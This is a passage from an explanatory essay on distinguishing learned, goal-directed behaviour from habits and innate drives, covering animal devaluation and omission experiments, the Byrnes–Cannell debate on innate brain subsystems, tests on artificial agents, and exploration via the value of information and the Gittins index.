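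A further experiment showed why. All the rats became ill straight after the sugar, but only half tasted it again before the test. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less, but the extra taste made no difference to the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that an action some way from the reward depends on how good the rat has found the reward, whereas an action right next to it responds more directly to signals of the reward. Heyes and Dickinson similarly warn that making rats thirsty instead of hungry changes how much they work for sugar water only if they have previously had both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty.

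### Cutting the link between action and outcome

Devaluation tests the desire. To test the belief, the experimenter leaves the outcome as good as ever and changes how far it depends on the action:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a lever delivers food with probability 0.1 in any second when the rat presses it and never otherwise. ΔP, the probability of food with a press minus the probability without one, is then 0.1. In contingency degradation, food also arrives with probability 0.1 in the seconds when the rat does nothing, so ΔP is zero. The rat loses no food, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. In an omission test, pressing cancels food that would otherwise have come, so ΔP is negative.

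If a rat presses a lever as a means to food and keeps track of what pressing does, it should stop when food is free or when pressing reduces the food it gets. If the rat has a drive to press, it should keep pressing when food is free, and perhaps even when pressing means less food.

In many experiments, pigeons that had learned to peck a lit disc, or key, for grain were then given grain whether or not they pecked. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes several in which this free grain arrived at similar intervals to the earned grain. Pecking often fell to almost nothing, which is good evidence that much of it had depended on producing the grain. Pecking that persists is harder to interpret, because free grain will sometimes arrive just after a peck and reward it by accident. An omission test removes this problem because each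 peck cancels the grain that would have followed it.

### Animals that give up food

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows, shop displays and television. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes training failures they saw over 14 years and more than 6,000 animals. They taught a pig to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually with one food reward for every four or five coins. The pig worked briskly at first, but over the following weeks it began to drop the coin on the way, root at it and toss it in the air repeatedly. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins some six feet, and it was no longer earning enough to eat. The Brelands thought the pig might not be hungry enough, so they made it hungrier, but the rooting grew stronger. They saw the same pattern repeatedly in other pigs.

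Other species behaved similarly. A raccoon that was supposed to drop two coins into a box spent minutes rubbing them together. Some chickens only had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide, but at least a fifth of them began dragging capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, which earned nothing. The Brelands called this pattern instinctive drift and point out that pigs root for food, raccoons rub and wash theirs, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects.

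If rooting were a learned means to food, it should have faded, because it delayed the food. It doesn't look like an old habit either, since the Brelands had rewarded carrying, and rooting displaced it. Their dancing chicken is weaker evidence. It had to stand on a platform for 15 seconds before being fed and scratched at the platform the whole time, but the Brelands concede that accidental reward could explain the scratching. They also picked their examples from a record of failures and ran no control groups, so we can't tell from the paper how common the drift is.

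Experiments on pigeons provide controls in which pecking either has no effect on food delivery or prevents it. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes how Brown and Jenkins lit a key shortly before delivering grain, which came whatever the bird did. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Psychologists call this autoshaping. Williams and Williams then added an omission rule, under which the key lit up for six seconds and any peck cancelled the grain for that trial. All ten birds that had this rule from the start began pecking, and nine persisted. Other birds, whose pecks had previously earned grain, kept pecking for over 1,000 trials after the rule was introduced, at only slightly lower rates.

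Pecking the lit key had never produced grain for the ten birds, so they can't have learned that it did. But they had learned something, because pigeons in the comparison conditions, where the light did not come before the food, did not reliably peck. Apparently the birds learned that the light predicts grain, and an innate tendency to peck at signs of food then made them peck the key.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff interpreted such cases differently. An animal under an omission rule still gets some food, and this might be enough to sustain a mistaken belief that approaching works. Chicks that had to run away from a food bowl to reach it, for example, still got about 30% of the available food. Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of a single pigeon. It pecked, lost its grain, gradually stopped pecking, began to receive grain again, and resumed pecking. It went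 through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Each time, grain that arrived when the bird had not pecked revived the pecking. An animal that believed pecking produced grain should have taken those trials as evidence against that belief.

Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, put an artificial agent through the same test. One part of their program plans, using what it has learned about the consequences of each action. Another part only learns how valuable each object is, and pulls the agent towards valuable ones. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets how much each part counts:

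score of an action = (1 − ω) × its planned advantage + ω × the learned value of the object it is aimed at

A simplified case shows where the cycle could come from. Let grain be worth 1, so that pecking has a planned advantage of −1 and holding back has 0, and let holding back get no bonus from the light. With ω at 0.6, pecking wins whenever the light's learned value is above 0.67. A light that has always preceded grain has a value of 1, so the agent pecks and loses the grain. The light's value then drops below 0.67, the agent holds back, the grain returns and the value climbs again. At ω = 0.2 the light would need a value above 4, which it can't reach, so the agent never pecks. (The real program chooses by probabilities, so its behaviour is less tidy.)

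Lesaint and colleagues use this weight to explain why pigeons differ. Most of the birds in the original study kept pecking at a reduced level and some learned to stop, while a later study by Sanabria and colleagues found much less persistence. The Lesaint program reproduces both results with different weights, as well as the finding that pigeons will move their pecks to a second light where pecking doesn't lose them food. However, Lesaint and colleagues tuned the settings by hand, and the two pigeon studies used slightly different procedures, which may account for some of the disagreement.

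### Habits also ignore devaluation

A behaviour that survives devaluation could be a habit rather than an innate drive. A habit is a learned behaviour that is triggered by its situation and no longer depends on the outcome's current value. For example, rats have to learn to press levers. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports that their pressing is normally goal-directed after limited training but becomes habitual after extensive training.

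An agent that acts on a learned value function without planning gives the same result. If the cat has learned to value the whir of the can opener at 1 and its food is spoiled while it is out of the house, the estimate stays at 1, because it changes only when the cat hears the whir and finds out what follows. If each disappointing dinner then removes a tenth of the estimate, the cat keeps running to the sound for food it doesn't want until the estimate falls below 0.1, which takes 22 dinners.

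In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats given amphetamine pressed the lever whether or not the food had been devalued. Across all the rats, those with an aversion to the food visited the food tray at 39% of their usual rate, compared with 109% for the others. So the aversion had worked, and some of the rats were pressing for food they had little interest in collecting.

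Dickinson argued in 1985 that a habit forms when the animal stops experiencing any connection between how much it does and how much it gets, so repetition may not be the cause. On a ratio schedule, a lever might deliver a pellet for every tenth press, so that 20 presses a minute earn two pellets and 40 earn four. On an interval schedule, it might deliver a pellet for the first press after a wait averaging 30 seconds, so that both rates earn about two pellets a minute. A rat that presses steadily on the interval schedule rarely notices that pressing makes a difference. Consistent with this, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that rats on ratio schedules remained goal-directed through overtraining, and apparently became more so.

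The idea doesn't explain every result. Some rats have remained goal-directed after 16 sessions on an interval schedule, and overtrained rats have been insensitive to devaluation when pressing a lever but sensitive to it when pulling a chain. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes learning that starts out insensitive to devaluation. Training length alone therefore doesn't show whether a response depends on its outcome.

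Researchers have had trouble producing habits in people by repetition alone, and they disagree on how to identify a habit. Health psychologists often ask people how automatic an action feels, and those who study skills measure how fast people perform it, but a fast and effortless action can still be goal-directed. One experiment that did make some people insensitive to a reward's value used video clips as rewards. During training, some people could choose between two actions, while others had only one available at a time, and both groups performed each action equally often. The experimenters then showed everyone one of the clips until they had had enough of it. The people who had trained with a choice now picked the action for the other clip, but the rest picked both equally. The amount of practice can't explain this difference. People with only one action available at a time may have had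 too few occasions to see what happened when they did something else.

Experimenters can distinguish a habit from a drive by letting the agent keep receiving the devalued outcome. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* pressed less once pressing produced the devalued pellets. A drive to press should not fade in this way, unless the bad pellets also punished pressing. Omission tests also need to run for long enough. A goal-directed animal that has learned over months that pressing is rewarded may well keep pressing through one session in which it isn't, but that experience is a poor explanation for pressing that continues for 1,000 trials.

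### A drive can respond to price

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a behaviour was purely instrumental because it declines when its payoff is removed. Agent 2 has a built-in reward of 0.45 for taking the key. It would accept a penalty of 0.6 to take the key while the door works, but not once someone bars the door. Its built-in reward is unchanged, but that reward alone is smaller than the penalty.

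Schwartz and Williams's *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* describes an experiment in which pigeons sometimes saw a red key, where pecking lost them grain, and sometimes a white key, where pecking made no difference. The birds were sensitive to the loss on the red key but still pecked it. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), Schwartz and Williams proposed that pigeons make two kinds of peck: short ones, which belong to their normal feeding pattern, and long ones. Selective rewards changed how often the long pecks occurred, but not the short ones. The total number of pecks would therefore fall under an omission rule, in which pecking loses the grain, even if the feeding pecks continued unchanged.

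Devaluation can also weaken a drive directly. A rat that has just eaten for an hour eats less, but this doesn't show that its hunger was a learned means to another goal.

Contingency degradation is a better test than omission for a weak drive because it removes the payoff without penalizing the behaviour. A more informative experiment varies how much the agent must give up to perform the behaviour, both with and without the payoff. The amount the agent will still give up once the payoff is gone, as agent 2 does for its key, does not depend on that payoff.

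| Test | Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Devaluation, outcome withheld | Behaviour drops at once | The outcome's current worth was affecting the behaviour |
| Devaluation, outcome withheld | No drop | Habit, drive, some other payoff, or an agent that hasn't registered the loss |
| Devaluation, outcome delivered for a long time | Behaviour persists | That outcome isn't what sustains it |
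| Contingency degradation, no added cost | Behaviour nearly stops | It depended on producing the outcome |
| Omission | Behaviour persists for hundreds of trials | It isn't a means to that outcome, though its trigger may be learned |
| Omission | Behaviour drops | A means, or a drive that the cost outweighed |

### Running the tests on an artificial agent

With a program, the experimenter can devalue an outcome by setting its reward to zero, rather than by making an animal ill. A program that uses its reward function whenever it plans will change its behaviour immediately, while one that acts on stored estimates or a fixed policy will carry on until it learns again. Freezing the program's learning therefore recreates the test with the disconnected lever, and switching learning back on recreates the test with real pellets. After enough retraining, a behaviour learned only as a means to the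 outcome should lose its value, while one that the reward function rewards directly should continue. For contingency degradation and omission, the experimenter changes the rules of the simulated environment and can then check whether the agent's predictions, if it makes any, reflect the change.

The experimenter can also edit an agent's memory. One test erases everything the agent has learned and retrains it with the payoff absent from the start, so that it cannot learn the behaviour as a means to that payoff. If the behaviour returns anyway, it has some other source, though this could be another reward that the experimenter overlooked. A narrower test erases only what the agent remembers from moment to moment. This suits behaviours such as exploration, whose payoff may come from later use of what the agent discovers.

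The horizon, or how far ahead the agent counts rewards, has no close equivalent in a rat. Setting the discount factor γ to zero and retraining produces an agent that counts only the next reward. Agent 1 then values taking the key at 0, because the door comes a step later, while agent 2 still values it at 0.45. The fully shaped agent, whose reward for the key always cancels out later, also takes the key if its reward numbers are unchanged, because it no longer counts the later losses. The horizon test can therefore reveal a reward that no change to the room could reveal, but it can't show whether that reward would affect an agent that looks further ahead.

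## Testing where a behaviour comes from

If a pigeon keeps pecking a lit key even though each peck deprives it of grain, it isn't pecking to get the grain. It may still have learned to peck for some other reason, so the next step is to investigate where the behaviour comes from. Steven Byrnes proposed five kinds of evidence about a behaviour's origin while arguing with Jacob Cannell, who also writes about artificial intelligence and the brain. Byrnes asks whether the behaviour appears before any relevant experience, whether its benefit comes too late for trial-and-error learning, whether it is heritable, whether it persists where it brings no benefit, and whether it involves involuntary expressions or control by the hypothalamus or brainstem. Cannell accepts that some behaviour is innate but thinks that animals, especially people, learn most of what Byrnes attributes to specific drives.

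### Behaviour that appears before experience

If an animal does something reliably the first time the occasion arises, it can't have learned to do it from the results. Very young or simple animals make the best subjects, because they can't have reasoned it out either. Byrnes's example is a mouse pup that runs away the first time it sees a bird-like shape.

The best-known experiment used older animals. In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put mice one at a time into a box with a screen for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. After ten minutes, a black disc appeared overhead and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the mouse's field of view in a quarter of a second, much as a diving hawk would. Most of the mice ran to the nest, and the rest froze. In the first group of ten, three began running before the disc had finished growing. A growing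 white disc, a shrinking white disc and a disc that only darkened did not trigger this rapid flight, and a black disc growing on a screen under the floor had no effect.

These mice were young adults, 8 to 12 weeks old, and had lived in groups in laboratory cages. In a Caltech announcement, Meister points out that they had never seen the disc before, that laboratories had bred their ancestors for dozens of generations, and that nothing bad ever followed the disc. So they hadn't learned about hawks, but they did have two months of other visual experience, which probably included human hands coming down at them. The mice housed at Harvard always fled, while some of those at Caltech froze, and Yilmaz and Meister suspect that housing made the difference. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* later reported both fleeing and freezing among 58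 adult males that were new to the display.

Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, tested whether young mice run for a shelter when they see a looming disc. Of twelve 16-day-old mice, which had opened their eyes only a few days earlier, eleven never did. Mice fled from about 18% of the discs at three weeks and 66% at four weeks. This increase seems to depend partly on experience, not only on an inherited response that matures late, because mice that spent the fourth week in darkness then fled only 22% of the time, compared with 54% for mice kept in a similar box with ordinary lighting. A further week of normal light didn't raise the rate, but mice that had also seen the disc once, in a test straight after the dark week, fled about 40% of the time a week later.

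Narushima and colleagues conclude that the escape response is not entirely innate and needs experience or learning to develop. The mice raised in the light had never seen the disc either, yet they fled, so the results don't show that mice ordinarily need to see a looming object first. None of the mice could have learned to flee as a means of avoiding harm, because the disc never harmed them. But a response can appear on first exposure and still depend on other experience the animal has had.

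### What isolation leaves in

The psychologist Daniel Lehrman made a similar point in 1953 against Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the study of animal behaviour in natural conditions. Lorenz held that instincts develop independently of experience. Ethologists supported such claims by rearing animals in isolation and showing that the behaviour still appeared. Lehrman replied that one has to ask what the animal was isolated from, because a rat reared alone can still learn from its own body, its food and the floor of its cage.

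Bernard Riess reared rats with nothing they could pick up and carry. They failed to build proper nests when he later gave them nesting material, which suggested that rats learn part of nest building by handling other things. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt repeated the experiment and noticed that Riess had tested his rats in an unfamiliar cage, where a rat tends to explore before it does anything else. Rats that Eibl-Eibesfeldt reared in the same way did build nests when he tested them in their home cages. Isolation rearing can therefore rule out a particular experience as the source of a behaviour, but only if the experimenter knows which experience the animal missed and gives it a fair chance to perform the behaviour.

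The psychologist Gregory Kohn says that Lehrman's paper put the ethologists on the defensive, and that the two sides met in Paris in 1954 to argue about instinct. He quotes Lehrman's colleague T. C. Schneirla, who thought researchers should work out how behaviour develops instead of sorting it into innate and acquired. That is sound advice for a biologist studying nest building, but someone who wants to know whether a rat would stop building nests if they became useless still needs to know whether the rat learned to build them because they were useful.

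### Payoffs that come too late

An animal can't learn a behaviour by trial and error if the benefit arrives months later, or only once in its life. Byrnes gives the example of play-fighting, whose main benefit presumably comes when the animal is grown.

Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels on liquid food in bare cages, so they had never handled a nut or dug a hole. When he gave them nuts, they carried them to a corner, scratched at the solid floor, pushed the nut down with their snouts and made covering movements with their paws. A squirrel in its first autumn has never run short of food in winter, so it can't have learned from experience what a store of nuts is for.

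A built-in reward can teach a behaviour whose benefit comes much later, if the reward itself arrives early enough. An essay in Asterisk describes how young songbirds memorise an adult's song and then practise it thousands of times. Some of their dopamine neurons, which help to signal reward, respond when a note comes out closer to the memorised song or further from it. The bird can learn from each match without knowing that a good song may attract mates.

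A distant payoff is evidence of a built-in drive only in animals and children who can't reason about the future or take advice, since people who can do so will save for retirement decades ahead. Cannell's objection applies even to animals. He thinks brains have a general drive for empowerment, meaning control over what happens to them later, and that this drive rewards animals for gaining useful skills long before the skills pay off. Byrnes answers that an animal often can't tell what will be empowering. For example, whether it helps to pocket lock picks in the morning depends on where one will be in the afternoon, and a newborn can't even guess. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans never do, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age.

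Cannell attributes this to anatomy, since a bat's long arms are better suited to flapping than a baby's short ones. Byrnes admits that he hasn't checked whether bats flap when raised away from other bats. Even if Cannell is right, the bat has an innate drive, though one much more general than a drive to flap. A distant payoff is good evidence that an innate drive rewards the behaviour, but it doesn't show how specific that drive is.

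### Heritability

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from genetic differences:

heritability = variance due to genes ÷ total variance

*Heritability and Genetic Correlations of Fear-Related Behaviour in Red Junglefowl* describes a way to measure fear in the wild ancestor of the chicken. Observers watched each 15-week-old bird in an arena for five minutes, then slid a plywood hawk over it and watched for five more, noting how often it froze, stood alert or explored. If close relatives are more alike in how often they freeze than distant relatives are, and growing up in more similar conditions doesn't explain this, then genes account for some of the variation in freezing.

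Byrnes argues that an innate drive would easily explain heritability and would pretty much require it. The second claim is too strong, because heritability measures how much of the variation between individuals comes from their genes, and everyone may share the same drive. Suppose the time that the birds in a flock spend frozen has a variance of 100, of which 20 comes from their genes, giving a heritability of 0.2. In a flock of genetically identical birds, the heritability would be zero, even if every bird froze at the sight of a hawk without having learned to. Yilmaz and Meister's mice came from an inbred strain whose members are almost identical genetically, so fleeing from the disc would have a heritability of about zero among them, whether it was innate or learned. The number of fingers on a human hand also has a low heritability, because most people who are missing a finger lost it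 in an accident. Selection tends to lower heritability by removing variants that work less well.

High heritability doesn't prove that a drive is innate. Robert Plomin and colleagues reported in 1990, from a study of adopted children, that genes influenced how much television the children watched, but evolution can't have produced a drive to watch television.

Byrnes relies on heritability most in his argument about social status. He says some people care about status much more than others, and that the difference depends on their genes and sex but not much on their family, and isn't correlated with intelligence. He is "pretty sure" of these facts but cites no study for them. He argues that this pattern would be odd if people cared about status only because it is useful for nearly any goal. Cannell replies that genes can tune the general settings of a learning system, such as how much weight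 it gives to curiosity compared with keeping its options open. A more curious child might become absorbed in how things work and never learn to care much about status. Differences in how much people care about status would then be heritable even though the interest itself was learned. Byrnes already sets aside effects that work through general intelligence, but his argument would be stronger if he could also show that the genetic differences remain among equally curious people.

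### Behaviour that persists where it does not pay

People get angry with fictional characters and with furniture, though neither can be deterred. Byrnes takes this as strong evidence that anger is innate. If people had learned anger for its effects on others, they should have learned to save it for targets that respond.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, describe how caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Because of climate change, migration and plant growth no longer coincide, yet the caribou still follow day length. Chen and Macosko attribute this to an innate drive. But a herd could also keep its old migration dates because the young follow their elders, so the mismatch alone doesn't rule out social learning.

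Byrnes recognises the more general difficulty that an animal might learn a simple rule but not its exceptions. Someone who has found that anger usually works may also use it where it doesn't. Habits also persist after they stop being rewarding, as the devaluation experiments showed. The evidence for an innate drive is strongest when the animal has had many chances to learn the exception and still ignores it.

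A behaviour that stops when it serves no purpose may still be innate. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, mice repeatedly saw a looming disc with nothing bad following it, and they reacted less and less, even though they had not learned the fear in the first place.

### Involuntary reactions and older parts of the brain

Byrnes cites evidence that some behaviours depend on innate machinery, and gives particular weight to evidence involving the hypothalamus or brainstem, which he thinks do not learn from scratch. For example, people everywhere laugh during play, and learning alone seems unlikely to give them all the same involuntary sound and expression. Injecting the peptide AgRP also makes an animal hungry. Byrnes also notes that rats without a cortex still play.

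Byrnes had earlier disagreed with Jessica Taylor, who suspected that people learn to fear heights. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the primary visual cortex, which conscious sight depends on, from mice with no experience of heights. The mice got worse at telling places apart in a test of learned fear, but on a high platform they trembled and explored the edge about as much as intact mice did. So their fear of heights didn't depend on the part of the brain that learns to recognise scenes. This supports Byrnes's view for mice, but doesn't rule out that people learn some of the fear. Similarly, *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a review, reports that stimulating the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, sets off defensive behaviour, while damage to it impairs the reaction to approaching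 objects.

However, experience can affect these regions too. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021) found a group of inhibitory neurons outside the cortex that can block a mouse's escape. The signals these neurons sent to the superior colliculus changed with the mouse's earlier experience of threats. So even if an older part of the brain controls a behaviour, learning may still have played a part in it.

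Producing a state by stimulation also doesn't show that the state is a drive. Chen and Macosko list thirst, itch and nausea among the states that researchers have produced in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells. They list despair, shame, generosity and déjà vu among those produced in people, and déjà vu is not a drive.

An innate reaction may also have a learned trigger. The essay in Asterisk gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The brainstem has no innate concept of a scientist. Byrnes suggests that certain circuits learn to predict the brainstem's reactions from the person's thoughts, and so connect new ideas to existing feelings. If so, the feeling of shame is innate, but which mistakes cause it depends on what the person has learned.

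### Prepared learning

Michael Cook and Susan Mineka studied a fear that rhesus monkeys have to learn, but learn far more readily about some things than others. Rhesus monkeys reared in the laboratory are usually not afraid of snakes. In experiments published in 1989 and 1990, Cook and Mineka showed such monkeys videotapes of another monkey reacting with terror, edited so that the same reaction appeared to be to a toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in another. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. This may be the finding that Taylor half remembered as being about children.

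Cook and Mineka tested whether flowers were harder to notice or learn about by using similar images as signals for food. The monkeys learned about flowers as readily as about snakes, so the difference was specific to fear.

A standard model of learning shows where the innate part could be. Let V be the strength of the fear, from 0 to 1, and let each viewing change it by

change in V = α × (1 − V)

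where α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.5 for snakes and 0.02 for flowers. Both fears start at zero. After three viewings the fear of snakes has reached 0.875 and the fear of flowers only 0.06. (These rates are invented for illustration.) A test on first exposure would find no fear of either and miss the difference, because what the monkey inherits here is a learning rate and not a fear.

A monkey that learns to fear snakes by watching other monkeys has not inherited the fear itself. The fear isn't an ordinary learned means to an end either, because the monkey has never been harmed by a snake and doesn't need to work out what one could do to it. An experimenter can detect an inherited readiness to learn such a fear only by giving animals the same lesson about different things and comparing how much they learn.

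### What "innate" means

These cases are hard to classify partly because researchers use "innate" in several senses. In 2006, Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson reviewed 26 candidate definitions, including "present at birth", "not learned", "found in every normal member of the species" and "hard to change". They found none entirely satisfactory. They also warned that scientists tend to assume these properties go together, which needs checking case by case.

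The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 2002 that the ordinary idea of innateness combines three separate ideas, namely that a trait is typical of the species, that it is part of the design produced by evolution, and that its development is insensitive to the environment. He recommended dropping the word and saying which of the three one means. "Innate" is ambiguous when applied to a mouse's flight from a looming disc, for example, because the behaviour is common among mice and very probably an adaptation, but a week of darkness weakens it.

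Richard Samuels, also writing in 2002, thought the word "innate" was still useful in psychology. On his account, a mental trait is innate if no psychological process, such as learning or reasoning, explains how a person acquired it. The explanation has to come from biology instead. By that test, a new craving caused by a blow to the head would count as innate, so Samuels adds that the trait must arise in normal development.

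Classifying an agent's motives requires only a narrower version of this idea, in which a trait is innate relative to a given learning process if that process did not produce it. The mouse's escape response is innate relative to learning from attacks, even if its visual system needs light to develop. The monkey's readiness to acquire a fear of snakes is innate relative to social learning, but the fear itself is not. The definition also applies to programs that learn in stages. If a language model learns to predict text and then learns from rewards, any tendencies it acquired in the first stage are innate relative to the second. A trait can be innate in this sense without being universal, useful or permanent.

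### A prior in the learner or a separate mechanism

Byrnes and Cannell agree that the cortex starts out without knowledge of the world, but they disagree about where the brain keeps what evolution supplied. In his chapter *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and begins with more or less random outputs. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem and can also act by itself.

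Byrnes's main argument for separate machinery is that the genome can't wire innate reactions to learned representations. For example, a mouse's visual cortex might learn to represent a growing dark shape overhead, but the genome doesn't specify which neurons will represent it and therefore can't connect them to the circuit for running away. To flee without having learned to, the mouse needs a second visual system whose layout the genome does specify. He identifies this system with the superior colliculus.

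Cannell describes the brain as one agent with a world model, a planner, a utility function, a value function and a rule for choosing actions. He attributes the mouse's flight to useful starting settings in the value function and the rule for choosing actions. He expects these settings to matter less in brains that do more learning, and he estimates that training a human brain takes about 10²⁵ operations, compared with 10²¹ for a cat's.

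Byrnes thinks this leaves something out, and he uses the robot with a fixed charging module to illustrate it. Another robot might have no such module but start with a high estimate of the value of going to the charger when its battery is low. The two would behave alike on their first day. If the charger stopped working, the second robot would revise its estimate and eventually stop going there, while the first would return every time its battery ran down. If an engineer removed the learning system, only the first would still find the charger.

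Experiments on mice resemble both tests, and the results are mixed. Fear of heights survives the loss of the visual cortex, as expected of a separate module. But the reaction to the looming disc weakens when nothing follows the disc, and this weakening depends on the hippocampus, which Byrnes puts in the Learning Subsystem. Perhaps the learned part of the brain can restrain an innate circuit without rewriting it. Nothing restrains the robot's module in this way, but Byrnes says that the robot is not a good model of the brain.

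Byrnes and Cannell disagree partly about words. Cannell doesn't assign his value function to particular brain regions, so he can describe a brainstem reflex as innate knowledge within it. They differ more substantially over how much specific content evolution provides. Byrnes believes babies have innate drives to stand, walk and grasp, and he points to the stepping movements newborns make long before they can walk. Cannell says people plainly learn to stand and walk, and that a general drive for control would be enough to make them do it. Byrnes replies that a learner should learn faster and more reliably with both the general drive and a few specific rewards, such as one for standing, than with the general drive alone, so evolution would probably have supplied both. That is a reason to expect specific drives, but each proposed drive still needs its own evidence.

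### Evidence from cell types

Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by their active genes, give Byrnes's division some anatomical support. The cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of types. Chen and Macosko, who review these atlases, explain this with the same two subsystems. A general learning system can grow by adding copies of the same few components, as an artificial neural network does. A system of innate drives and reflexes needs different circuits for different jobs, and so accumulates cell types.

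Several atlases show the variety of cells, but the explanation for it is a proposal. The review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It is also not independent confirmation of Byrnes's theory, because it credits him with inspiring the idea of the subsystems and helping during the writing. The essay in Asterisk is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details".

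The atlases also show great variety in the thalamus, which Chen and Macosko include in neither subsystem. Many of the specialised cells may have nothing to do with motives. Chen and Macosko's own example of a complicated innate circuit is the one for swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles and keeps food out of the airway. Counting cell types can't show whether a circuit makes an animal want something or helps it swallow. To establish that the hypothalamus contains a drive for status, for instance, researchers would have to find the cells and show that stimulating or silencing them changes how much an animal cares about its rank. Byrnes says he knows of no region where stimulation makes people feel that they have high status.

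## Exploration worked out from the value of information

Before we credit an animal or a program with a drive to explore, it helps to know how much it would explore without one. Suppose an agent cares only about coins and can play two slot machines, one old and one new. It knows that the old machine pays one coin on 55% of pulls. The new machine also pays one coin at some fixed rate, but the agent doesn't know the rate and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). It therefore expects 0.5 coins from a pull on the new machine.

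With one pull left, the agent should use the old machine, because 0.55 is more than 0.5. With two pulls left, using the old machine twice is worth 1.10. If the agent starts with the new machine instead, it gets to see a result before its second choice. After s wins and f losses, its estimate of the new machine's rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), so one win raises the estimate to 2/3 and one loss lowers it to 1/3. It will stay after a win and go back to the old machine after a loss, so it expects

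0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108.

The agent tries the new machine first, although nothing rewards it for novelty and it expects the first pull to pay less than the old machine would.

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by knowing something before it chooses. Here the second pull is worth 0.608 on average if the agent has already seen a result from the new machine, and 0.55 if it hasn't. The information is therefore worth 0.058, which is more than the expected loss of 0.05 on the first pull. If the old machine paid 0.56, the expected loss would be greater than the value of the information, and an agent with two pulls would not try the new machine. With three pulls, it would try the new machine as long as the old one paid less than about 0.59.

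### Planning over future beliefs

The same reasoning works over longer periods if the agent treats its own beliefs as part of its situation. Researchers call this Bayes-adaptive planning. The agent's beliefs about the new machine come down to two counts, a and b, which both start at 1. A win adds 1 to a, and a loss adds 1 to b. Goodman (2009), in *Lecture 5*, a set of notes on a Stanford lecture by Ashish Goel, draws the possible futures as a tree that branches at each pull into a win and a loss. If the old machine pays λ a pull and the discount factor is γ, the value of the agent's situation is the larger of

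λ/(1 − γ) and m + γ[m × V(a + 1, b) + (1 − m) × V(a, b + 1)],

where m = a/(a + b) is the current estimate and V is the value of the situation after the next result. The first quantity is what the agent gets by using the old machine for ever. It doesn't need to consider using the old machine for a while and then trying the new one, because the old machine teaches it nothing about the new one. The second quantity is the expected payout from trying the new machine now, plus the discounted value of choosing well afterwards. Neither contains a reward for exploring.

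The tree becomes unmanageable with many unknown machines. Ten machines with 100 possible states each have 100¹⁰ joint states (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014, *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*). In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins proved that the agent can avoid this problem by giving each machine a number, calculated from that machine alone, and always pulling the one with the highest number. This works because a machine's state doesn't change while the agent plays another.

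The Gittins index of a machine is the sure payoff per pull that the agent would find exactly as attractive as starting on that machine. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, describes it as the highest fee per pull that a gambler would pay to keep playing, if he could quit whenever he liked. For any rule about when to quit, one can calculate

(expected discounted payout before quitting) ÷ (expected discounted number of pulls before quitting),

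and the index is the highest value that any rule achieves. Let γ be 0.9, and let the agent quit the new machine if the first pull loses but otherwise stay for ever. All the pulls after the first have a total discounted weight of 9, so the expected payout is 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 × 0.667 = 3.5 and the expected number of pulls is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. This gives 0.636. Quitting at the first loss, whenever it comes, gives 0.677. The best rule also forgives a loss that follows two wins, and Weber's table puts the index at 0.7029. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, had calculated 0.7028.

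So an agent that expects 0.5 from the new machine would choose it over a sure 0.70. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the index as combining an action's expected payoff with the value of the information it brings, and here the information adds about 0.2. The value of information can also reverse the ranking of two uncertain options. In Weber's table, a machine with counts of 2 and 3 has an index of 0.5163, while one with counts of 6 and 7 has 0.5156. The agent should play the first, though its estimated rate is 0.40 and the other's is 0.46. To an onlooker, this would look much like a preference for the less familiar machine.

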